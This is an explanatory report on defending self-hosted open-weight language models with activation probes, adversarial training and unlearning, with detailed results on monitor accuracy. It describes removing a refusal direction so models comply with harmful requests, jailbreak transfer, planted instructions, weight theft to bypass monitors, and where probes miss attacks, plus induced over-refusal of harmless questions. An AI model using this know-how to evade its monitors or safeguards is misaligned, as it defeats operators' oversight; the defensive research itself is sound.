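# Activation monitoring, adversarial training and unlearning as defences for self-hosted open-weight language models

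## What an organisation can do when it holds the model's weights

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Most organisations use language models through an API, an interface that sends text to a company such as OpenAI or Google and returns text. An organisation can also self-host an open-weight model, which means downloading it and running it on machines the organisation controls. The organisation is then the model's operator and takes on the work of keeping users from misusing the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with two open-weight models, warns that some developers and enterprises will have to add their own safeguards to match those built into OpenAI's API.

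An operator that holds the weights has white-box access to the model. It can read the numbers the model computes while producing an answer (its activations), calculate how changing them would change the answer, and edit the weights. Several defences need this access. Activation monitors read the activations as the model runs and flag suspected problems. Adversarial training makes a model harder to misuse by training it on inputs that make it fail. Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. How well each defence appears to work depends a good deal on how researchers test it.

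### From tokens to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The two gpt-oss models use a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. A model looks up each token in a learned table to get a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. This running total is called the residual stream, and *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes it as the model's "working memory".

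Each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, makes two additions. An attention block brings in information from the current token and the tokens before it. A small neural network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then processes each position separately. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, with positional information and normalisation left out:

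$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the activation, or hidden state, of the token at position $i$ as it enters layer $l$. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. It picks the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

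The volume of activation data is large but manageable. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers for Llama 8B, 80 layers and 8,192 numbers for Llama 70B, and 36 layers and 2,880 numbers for gpt-oss-120b. One token passing through Llama 70B therefore produces about 655,000 numbers, counting one vector per layer. A detector seldom needs them all. A single layer may be enough, and the vector at the last token of a prompt carries information about everything before it, because attention lets each token draw on earlier ones.

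To train a model, a developer first chooses a loss, which is a number that is high when the model does badly. For a language model, it is usually the negative log-probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The gradient lists, for each weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation can be done for the input or the activations while the weights stay fixed. It then shows which small change to the input or activations would most increase the probability of a chosen output.

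Fine-tuning is more training from a different starting point. The operator begins with the released weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and a dataset of prompts $x$ with desired answers $y$, and adjusts the weights to minimise

$$-\sum_k \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{1:k-1})$$

averaged over the dataset. The architecture stays the same and the weights move, often not very far. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, build their whole analysis on the observation that a fine-tuned model usually keeps much of the internal representation of its parent. That cuts both ways for an operator. A detector built before fine-tuning has some chance of working afterwards, and so does an attack that somebody developed on the public version.

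### A direction for refusal

Activations are of little use for defence unless someone can tell what they represent. The simplest way to find out is to take two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, average the activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. The resulting vector points from the second average to the first.

Arditi and colleagues used this recipe to look for refusal. They took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, ran a chat model on both, and recorded the activations at the template tokens, the fixed markers that follow a user's instruction and tell the model to begin its reply. For each layer $l$ and each of these positions $i$ they computed

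$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean over harmful prompts and $\nu$ the mean over harmless ones. That gives one candidate per layer and position. A further 32 prompts of each kind served to pick the candidate that changed refusal most and other behaviour least.

The averages alone would show only a correlation, so the researchers subtracted the component along the chosen direction from the activations at every layer and position. They then gave each model 100 harmful instructions, and models that had refused nearly all of them now complied with many. Adding the vector at a single layer made models refuse harmless requests. One model, asked for the health benefits of yoga, replied that the information could be dangerous. Both effects appeared in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Refusal in these models is therefore easy to find and disrupt,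 at least for someone who can access the activations.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) still uses this method, with 450 prompts of each kind, and scales the result to length one. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) uses gradient-based search instead of averages to find directions that control refusal.

Models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions rather than a single one, according to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Activations at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the prompt was harmful, while those at the last token of the template clustered by whether the model was going to refuse. To test whether the two directions were distinct, the researchers asked the model whether harmless instructions could cause harm. Pushing the activations along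 the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "no" to "yes", while pushing them along the refusal direction left it at "no".

Some jailbreaks (inputs written to make a model produce what its training taught it to refuse) weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely in place. Fine-tuning the models to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. A monitor that reads this signal could therefore catch requests that the model no longer refuses. The experiments covered three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the newest from 2024, so an operator of a large reasoning model should check whether the result holds for that model. Zhao and colleagues also found that Llama-3-Instruct-8B refused 58.9% of harmful instructions when they left out the template tokens after the instruction, compared with 96% when they included them. A self-hosting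 operator configures that template and can lose part of the model's safety training by setting it up incorrectly.

### Reading, differentiating, rewriting

An organisation that can read a model's activations can build an activation monitor. The main component is usually a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra work is running the probe (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). When the probe's score passes a threshold, the operator's software can stop the reply or pass the case to a slower, more accurate detector. The monitor doesn't change the weights, so any reply it lets through is the same as it would have been without the monitor. The operator can retrain or withdraw the monitor at any time.

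Someone who can only send prompts has to look for a model's weak points by trying different wordings. An operator who holds the weights can use gradients to compute which change to a prompt, or directly to an activation, pushes the model hardest towards a harmful answer. Adversarial training then trains the model to behave well under that change. Latent adversarial training is the variant that changes the activations instead of the text.

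Adversarial training and unlearning both change the model's weights. A model that refuses a question may still contain the answer, which unlearning aims to remove. A related method, circuit breaking, fine-tunes the model so that its activations on harmful content move away from their original values and the harmful output becomes incoherent.

The term "white-box" can overstate the operator's access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data and the training pipeline as part of white-box access, and someone who downloads an open-weight model generally gets neither. The definition in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) fits the operator better: activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. Without the training data, the operator cannot filter out hazardous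 material before the model learns it, and can only choose a model whose developer did so.

### What a closed API gives its customer

A closed API returns text to the customer. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes that some services also return the probability of the output, which measures how strongly the model favoured an answer but gives no information about the layers that produced it.

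Some providers offer fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies examples, and the provider runs the training and keeps the new weights on its own machines. In categories drawn up for outside evaluators, Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on custom data as partial, "grey-box" access, and fine-tuning with a custom loss function as part of full white-box access. This difference determines which defences the customer can use. Circuit breaking, for example, needs a loss that refers to activations, so the customer can't use it through a service that accepts only pairs of prompts and answers.

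OpenAI is phasing out even this limited service. According to the schedule in its *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on May 7, 2026, and those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. The remaining customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. Google and Anthropic still offered managed fine-tuning through cloud platforms when Tessl, a software vendor, reviewed the market after OpenAI's announcement.

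Providers of closed models hold the weights, so they can also use all the white-box defences described above. Kramár and colleagues report that Google has put activation probes into user-facing versions of Gemini, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's activations at every token it produces. Access to these defences depends on who holds the weights, whatever the model's licence. An enterprise that builds on another company's closed model has only its own logs, prompts and records of tool use, and must trust the provider for the rest. Providers could in principle expose activations or gradients through an API without releasing the weights, which Charnock and colleagues discuss for safety evaluators, but ordinary customers cannot count on such access.

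### Who attacks, and with which weights

An operator has to distinguish the public weights, which anyone can download, from the served weights, which it runs for its users. If the operator runs the download unchanged, the two are identical, and any attacker who knows which model it is can study the same weights. Fine-tuning makes the served weights differ from the public ones, though often only slightly, as Tan and colleagues argue.

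The typical attacker is a user of the service, who can send prompts, read the replies and try again. This user can also download the public version of the model and develop attacks offline.

An attacker can also reach the model indirectly, by planting instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for someone else. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to rank conflicting instructions by source, with system messages at the top and tool output at the bottom. This ranking is learned behaviour, so an attacker can try to write instructions that override it. A monitor trained only on users' harmful requests may also miss a planted instruction, because the user's own request may be harmless.

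An outsider may steal the served weights, or an insider may leak them. Whoever has a copy can run it without the operator's monitor and compute gradients against the same model the operator is defending. Only defences built into the weights remain in the copy. OpenAI lists checkpoint encryption and stricter isolation among the protections it adopted around its closed model GPT-6 Astra. Theft is usually less serious for the operator of an open-weight model, because most of what a thief would gain is already free to download. The operator mainly risks exposing any private data used in fine-tuning and letting the thief practise against the exact defences in use.

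The last attacker studies the public model and has no contact with the service. In Tan and colleagues' version of this threat model, the attacker has full access to the public model and knows that the target was fine-tuned from it, but does not know the fine-tuning data and cannot query the target. They found that jailbreaks developed on the parent model worked on the fine-tuned version more often than jailbreaks developed on unrelated models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports a consistent result from 380 pairs drawn from 20 open-weight models. A jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two had similar internal representations. A real attacker who also has an account with the service is better placed than the one Tan and colleagues describe.

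| Attacker | Public weights | Served weights | Contact with the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of the service | Can download them | Only if identical to the public ones | Sends prompts, sees replies |
| Author of planted text | Can download them | Only if identical to the public ones | Indirect, often sees no reply |
| Thief or leaker | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Student of the public version | Yes | Only if identical to the public ones | None |

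### The operator's problem and the developer's

Much of the research on open-weight safety takes the perspective of the developer who releases the weights and loses control of them on release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how strangers can then switch off any safeguard outside the model, fine-tune away those inside it, and pass on copies that nobody can recall. It gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues also concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can only make removing them more laborious.

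Their agenda gives little attention to filters and monitors, because a developer cannot rely on tools that anyone who holds the weights can easily disable. Some of these tools are still among the most useful to an operator. The operator runs the monitor on its own machines, and users who only send prompts cannot turn it off.

Published failures also have to be reinterpreted for the operator's situation. Suppose a paper shows that fine-tuning restores what a safeguard removed. For the developer releasing the model, that nearly refutes the safeguard, because anyone who downloads the model could do the same. On the operator's service, only someone with access to the served weights could. Users have to get past the safeguard with text, and a defence that fails quickly under fine-tuning might still hold up well against prompts, though that needs a separate test.

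The operator regularly fine-tunes the served weights. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe when released, even if the training data contains no harmful examples. A company that adapts a model to its customer-service records may therefore weaken the model's refusals by accident. It has reason to repeat its safety tests after each round of training, and to care about tamper resistance even if nobody steals the weights.

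Unlearning changes only the copy the operator serves. A determined, well-equipped person can still download the public copy, but the operator's own service will not be the source of the removed knowledge. This offers some protection against users who lack the hardware or skill to run a model themselves.

### What different tests can show

Researchers most commonly test a monitor by running it on labelled harmful and harmless inputs, then reporting the false positive rate (the share of harmless inputs it flags) and the miss rate (the share of harmful inputs it lets pass). These rates show how well the monitor separates inputs similar to those in the test set. Good test sets deliberately differ from the training data. Kramár and colleagues used no prompt in both training and testing, and kept very long inputs and known jailbreaks for testing only.

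The important distinction among attacks on a defence is between static and adaptive ones. A static attack, such as a published list of jailbreak prompts, is fixed before anyone knows the defence. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and designs against it. Results against the two can differ widely. Kramár and colleagues report probes that rival a full language model as a classifier on their labelled test sets, but also say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. One successful adaptive attack proves that the defence has a hole, while a failed one shows only that this attacker did not find one with the time and access available.

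The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful output, and it depends on how replies are judged harmful. Arditi and colleagues scored every reply twice, once by searching for stock refusal phrases and once with a separate model trained to recognise harmful content. An incoherent reply contains no refusal, so the phrase search counts it as compliance. This can make circuit breaking, which aims to produce incoherent output, look far less effective than it is.

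Testing whether unlearning worked requires trying to bring the knowledge back, usually by fine-tuning the model slightly and asking again. If the answers return, the method hid the knowledge rather than removing it. OpenAI ran a related test before it released gpt-oss-120b. It fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity, and its advisory group concluded that the result still fell short of the company's "High" capability threshold. This is evidence of the most a hostile downloader could extract at the time, but little evidence of how the model behaves behind an operator's API.

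Transfer tests run attacks developed on the public weights against a modified model. This is the closest imitation of an attacker who downloads the original model and then attacks the service that runs the modified one. An organisation can measure the cost, delay and false-alarm rate on real traffic only in live deployment. It can't measure the miss rate there, because nobody labels the requests that were not flagged.

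Some experiments run several defences at once, which can show whether they fail on the same inputs. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of attacks and a model trained to resist attacks complies with 10% of them. If the failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if the same prompts defeat both, 10% still get through and the second defence adds no protection.

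## Detecting harmful use from activations: results on labelled data

An operator who wants an activation monitor first has to build a probe, and most published evidence on probes comes from tests on labelled exchanges.

### Building a probe

The operator collects exchanges with the model, labels each one harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and saves the activations at one or more layers. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in an activation vector $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and turns the total into a probability:

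$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any total to a number between 0 and 1. Training searches for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy loss

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one. The loss is highest when the probe is confident and wrong. The language model's own weights stay fixed. For Llama 70B, whose activation vectors hold 8,192 numbers, a linear probe has 8,193 parameters. Like the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found by subtracting averages, $w$ is a direction in activation space, but training picks it for how well it separates the labelled examples.

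Researchers can't know in advance which layer will work best, so they usually try several and keep the one that does best on validation data, which is labelled data held back from training. *PRISM* (2026), a study of unsafe tool calls, fits a probe at every layer of three open models and selects layer 18 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, 21 of 34 in Ministral-3-8B and 26 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (2025), Tillman and Mossing got their best results on OpenAI's GPT-4o about three quarters of the way through the network. The search takes little compute, and an operator that switches to another model should repeat it.

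### Turning many token scores into one

A prompt of $n$ tokens gives $n$ activation vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$, and the operator needs one score for the whole prompt. The simplest way to get it is to average the token scores:

$$S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (w \cdot h_j + b)$$

An attention probe learns which tokens deserve weight. It has a second learned vector, $q$, that sets the weights, while $v$ does the scoring:

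$$S_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\,(v \cdot h_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp(q \cdot h_k)}$$

A third design slides a short window of $m$ tokens along the prompt, takes the attention-weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest:

$$S_{\text{window}} = \max_{t}\ \frac{\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t} a_j\,(v \cdot h_j)}{\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t} a_j}$$

In the Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues, $m$ is 10. Their attention and window probes follow these pooling formulas, but they first pass each activation through a small neural network, and they sum the results of several scorers, called heads.

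An example with invented numbers shows how averaging can miss a harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose the passage has 200 tokens that score +10 each, every other token scores −1, and the monitor raises an alarm above zero. In a prompt of 2,000 tokens the mean is +0.1, just enough for an alarm. In a prompt of a million tokens the mean is −0.998, almost the same as the −1 a harmless prompt would get. Attention weighting also misses the passage in the long prompt, even if each harmful token gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary one. The short prompt then scores +9.4, but in the long prompt the 999,800 ordinary tokens still hold 97% of the weight and the score is −0.68, whereas the window probe gives +10 for both prompts.

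Taking the maximum score across windows makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. A million-token prompt contains nearly a million windows, and one harmless window with a high score is enough to cause a false alarm.

### Thresholds and rare events

To turn scores into decisions, the operator has to set a threshold above which exchanges are flagged. Lowering it catches more harmful exchanges but also flags more harmless ones. Many papers instead report the AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. However, AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that no operator could use.

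McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that their probes on Llama-3.3-70B reached a mean AUROC above 0.91. But with the threshold set so that 1% of harmless exchanges triggered an alarm, the best probe caught only 43% of the exchanges it was meant to catch. The best language-model monitor in the comparison caught 55%.

Even a 1% false positive rate may be far too high, because serious misuse is rare. Take a service that handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 90 of the 100. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, or about 1,000. The share of alarms that are real, known as precision, is

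$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F} = \frac{90}{90 + 1{,}000} \approx 8\%$$

with $\pi$ the share of harmful exchanges, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate. On a test set that is half harmful, the same monitor would have a precision of 99.9%.

Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%. At the original settings, an operator that blocked every flagged exchange would block about eleven harmless exchanges for each harmful one, so the flags are better used to trigger a second check.

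### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues built their probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to identify because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. The small training set contained 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. For each probe design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error.

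Four of the nine test sets contain harmless prompts:

- ordinary short traffic, here coding requests from a different Google product than the one that supplied the training traffic (33,132 prompts);
- ordinary long traffic, in which coding requests sit beside whole code repositories, averaging more than 900,000 tokens (812 prompts);
- short look-alikes, such as a question about how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach;
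- multi-turn look-alikes, conversations about security that never turn malicious.

The other five contain attacks: short ones; long ones with the harmful request before, after or among the repositories; conversations that become malicious over several turns; short attacks combined with publicly known jailbreaks; and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote.

To compare designs on one number, the researchers averaged the nine error rates $e_i$ with weights:

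$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{misses} \\ 2 & \text{false alarms on look-alikes} \\ 50 & \text{false alarms on ordinary traffic} \end{cases}$$

They chose each probe's threshold to minimise this quantity on validation data. The weight is 50 because nearly all real traffic is ordinary.

The table below gives the false positive rates. The three Gemini rows are for language models given a written instruction to classify each prompt. "Selected" is the window probe the researchers used in their later experiments.

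| Classifier | Ordinary, short | Ordinary, long | Look-alike, short | Look-alike, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 25.5% | 14.8% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 7.0% | 4.9% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 0.1% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| Selected (windows) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 11.5% |
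| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 3.3% |
| Highest single token | 0.3% | 7.8% | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Linear, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 8.2% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 16.8% | 75.4% |

The miss rates and the weighted error for the same classifiers:

| Classifier | Short | Long | Multi-turn | Jailbreaks | Rewritten | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
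| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
| Selected (windows) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
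| Highest single token | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 8.63% |

The results on long attacks confirm the dilution problem. The mean-pooled linear probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. The selected probe missed 3% of the long attacks, although it was trained without long prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed 1.3%, but its training cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory.

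The linear probe may have been poorly trained. On public datasets with the open model Gemma-2 9B, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, against 0.94 for an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work. They attribute the difference to training settings tuned for larger probes. Poor training could explain some of the gap in the Gemini tables, but probably not on long prompts, where the attention probe also missed 88%.

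A probe can have a low miss rate because it flags many inputs, including harmless ones. The moving-average probe, which Anthropic researchers had proposed for long prompts, missed only 14% of the rewritten attacks, fewer than any other classifier in the table. But it also flagged three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

The selected probe still missed 42% of rewritten attacks and 26% of multi-turn ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% and 14%, so a full language model has an advantage on attacks that differ from the training examples. A window probe with a different pooling rule at run time has a weighted error of 2.50%, which is worse than Flash and Pro, although the paper claims in one passage that this probe beats all the language models.

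Recomputing the weighted errors from the nine columns reproduces the published figures with a weight of 2 on misses, not the stated 5. At a weight of 5, Flash would come to about 3.1% and the selected probe to about 4.2%, so Flash's lead would be wider.

None of these small differences is very certain. The study used bootstrapping to estimate how the results would vary if the researchers trained and selected the probes again. The selected probe beat both linear baselines in every bootstrap comparison, but it beat the design from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the better versions, only 51% of the time, effectively a tie. The error bars on the probes are wide even though they reflect only the random starting points and leave out the noise from limited test data. All the false positive rates on multi-turn look-alikes are multiples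 of about 1.64%, which implies that the test set had only 61 of these conversations. It had 812 ordinary long prompts, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean less than one false alarm, and the study is too small to show whether any probe gets that low on long traffic.

The choice of weights also changes the results considerably. In an alternative run with the weight on misses set to 1, the selected design's false positive rate on ordinary short traffic fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, but the design missed 70% of rewritten attacks instead of 42%. An operator who uses Google's threshold is therefore also accepting Google's view of how bad a false alarm is.

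### Sending doubtful cases to a language model

On the million exchanges in the earlier example, a false positive rate of 0.7% would produce about 7,000 false alarms. A cascade deals with this by letting the probe decide only the clear cases. The operator sets two thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, and compares the probe's score $s$ with both:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask a language model} & \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

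In the Gemini study, the best combination of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed about 8% of cases to Flash and had a lower weighted error than either alone. An appendix gives the share as roughly 3% for the same setting, so the exact figure is unclear. Most settings had overlapping confidence intervals, and Kramár and colleagues warn against reading much into their ranking. The evidence for a reduction in language-model calls is stronger than the evidence for a gain in accuracy.

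Using a strong language-model classifier less often can improve the result when it and the probe make different mistakes, because the probe is then sometimes right where the language model is wrong. *Activation Monitoring*, an early comparison of probes with text classifiers, reports that the errors of the two are uncorrelated. McKenzie and colleagues similarly found that combining their probe with a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B beat the probe alone, even though the Gemma model performed worse than the probe. With their strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the cascade saved computation but did not raise the best score.

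An operator would need to change the rule for choosing doubtful cases before using it. The rule ranks all exchanges by probe score, sends those closest to the median to the language model, and averages the two scores. On test sets that are half high-stakes, the median falls between the classes. In live traffic where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the median exchange is plainly harmless, so the language model would review plainly harmless exchanges instead of doubtful ones. Sending it the exchanges that score between two fixed thresholds avoids this problem.

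In any cascade, a harmful request that the probe scores below $\tau_1$ never reaches the language model, so a better language model would not catch it. The operator should therefore set $\tau_1$ low and judge the probe mainly by the harmful requests it misses, since a false alarm at this stage only adds one extra check.

### Which probe is best

How well a probe performs depends heavily on what it has to detect. McKenzie and colleagues looked for high-stakes interactions, in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. These include legitimate requests, such as those for medical advice. The researchers used GPT-4o to write the training examples and filtered out those that a simple word count could classify. They then tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental-health posts and tool-use conversations.

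Attention, a softmax-weighted average and the plain mean did best of the six pooling methods. The maximum and the window probe, which did so well on long Gemini prompts, were less accurate here, and the last token did consistently poorly. The researchers suggest that whether an exchange is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation. By contrast, when an attack is hidden in a million tokens of code, almost every token is irrelevant. Kramár and colleagues also found ordinary attention probes hard to beat on the public datasets, where test and training data came from the same source.

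Tillman and Mossing found nearly the opposite of the high-stakes result for simple pooling. In their tests on GPT-4o, averaging activations was much worse than using only the last token. They rescaled each vector to length one before averaging, and they tested for harassment, violence, false answers and the sentiment of film reviews, so either the method or the task could explain the disagreement. Their poor results for maximum pooling conflict less with the Gemini results than they seem to, because they took the maximum of each number in the activation vector separately and then trained a probe on the result, while the Gemini probes compute scores first and then take the maximum.

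They mainly tested whether extra computation makes a better probe, and they tried two ways of using it. A prompted probe adds a question after the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and reads the activations at the end of the prompt. The model has to process the added question on every check. The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Most of the extra computation for this method happens before deployment. OpenAI's autoencoder had about 512,000 features and was trained on 136 billion tokens, then fine-tuned on chat data.

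Prompted probes needed the fewest labelled examples and generalised well, such as from English to other languages. Sparse-autoencoder probes, using each feature's maximum over the text, also beat probes on raw activations when there was enough data, but in two of four tests on unfamiliar data they did worse than a plain last-token probe. Combining the two approaches improved results little. Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probes when an operator can spare the extra computation, and sparse autoencoders when it can spare computation for training but not for running the monitor. They also report anecdotally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly beat their best probes. Such a model is worth including in an operator's comparison if it has plenty of labelled data.

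The two groups also got different results when they compared probes with prompting. In the OpenAI experiments, probes with enough training data beat asking the model whether a passage was harmful. On the high-stakes task, prompted Llama-3.3-70B beat the probe trained only on synthetic data. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the difference to their more carefully tuned prompts and to the larger gap between their synthetic training data and the real test data. An operator can narrow that gap by adding labelled examples from the target dataset to the probe's training data. As few as 32 examples improved the probe, and with more it overtook the prompted model.

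A more complex probe brings less. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend the linear probe with terms that capture how the numbers in an activation vector act in combination. With $z$ the mean activation of a prompt, the score up to degree $n$ is

$$P_n(z) = b + w \cdot z + \sum_{k=2}^{n} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r^{(k)} \big(u_r^{(k)} \cdot z\big)^k$$

The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. The vectors $u$ and coefficients $\lambda$ add the combinations, with $R$ set to 64. Training adds one degree at a time and freezes the earlier ones, so the operator can stop after any term and still have a working classifier. This lets a single probe work as a cascade, stopping early on clear cases and computing the higher terms only for doubtful ones.

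On WildGuardMix, a public set of about 86,800 training and 1,700 test examples that includes many adversarial prompts, raising the probe's degree from one to five increased the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is given here out of 100, from 88.0 to 88.9 on Gemma 3 27B and from 86.7 to 88.1 on GPT-OSS 20B. On Qwen3-30B the gain was 0.04 points. All the probes scored about 95 to 98 on validation data and about 83 to 89 on the test set. That drop is several times larger than any difference between designs, so better training data would probably help more than a better formula. The method also averages the activations before computing anything else, so adding terms cannot recover the signal from a short passage once averaging has diluted it.

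### Risky tool calls

Many self-hosted models run as agents, which work through a task in steps and can call external tools. Operators would like a warning before an agent takes an action such as sending an e-mail or changing a password. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes for this at the bank Barclays on two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. One probe predicts whether the next step requires a tool. The other sorts the next tool call into low, medium or high risk. Both average the activations of the last 32 tokens before the action and convert them into sparse-autoencoder features.

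On held-out examples from NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling data, the tool-need probe was right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. The risk probe was more accurate, at 90.3% and 88.5%, but Tatsat and Shater consider the tool-need signal more stable. If most tool calls belong to one risk level, a classifier can reach high accuracy while missing many calls of a rarer level, which would be a serious flaw in a safety monitor if the rarer level were the dangerous one.

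The labels are a further weakness. Tatsat and Shater assigned risk levels by keyword group, rating read-only lookups as low risk and authentication, outbound messages or dangerous commands as high. A probe could score well by detecting the same words in the conversation, and a text filter might then be enough, without access to activations. The labels also describe the correct next step in the dataset, which may differ from what the model was about to do. *PRISM* avoids this problem by labelling its probes' training data with the tool calls the model actually produced.

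Probes on raw activations were more accurate than probes on sparse-autoencoder features, whereas OpenAI's researchers found the opposite when they had enough data. Tatsat and Shater still kept the autoencoder because it lets an auditor look up which features triggered an alarm, such as signals for password changes or account permissions. A bank may well accept some loss of accuracy for that ability, but an operator has less reason to if it only wants to stop bad calls.

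Some evidence suggests that such probes capture more than surface wording. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), probes on middle-layer activations detected kinds of tool-calling errors that were absent from their training data. These were mistakes rather than deliberate misuse, and it is not yet known whether the result carries over to harmful calls.

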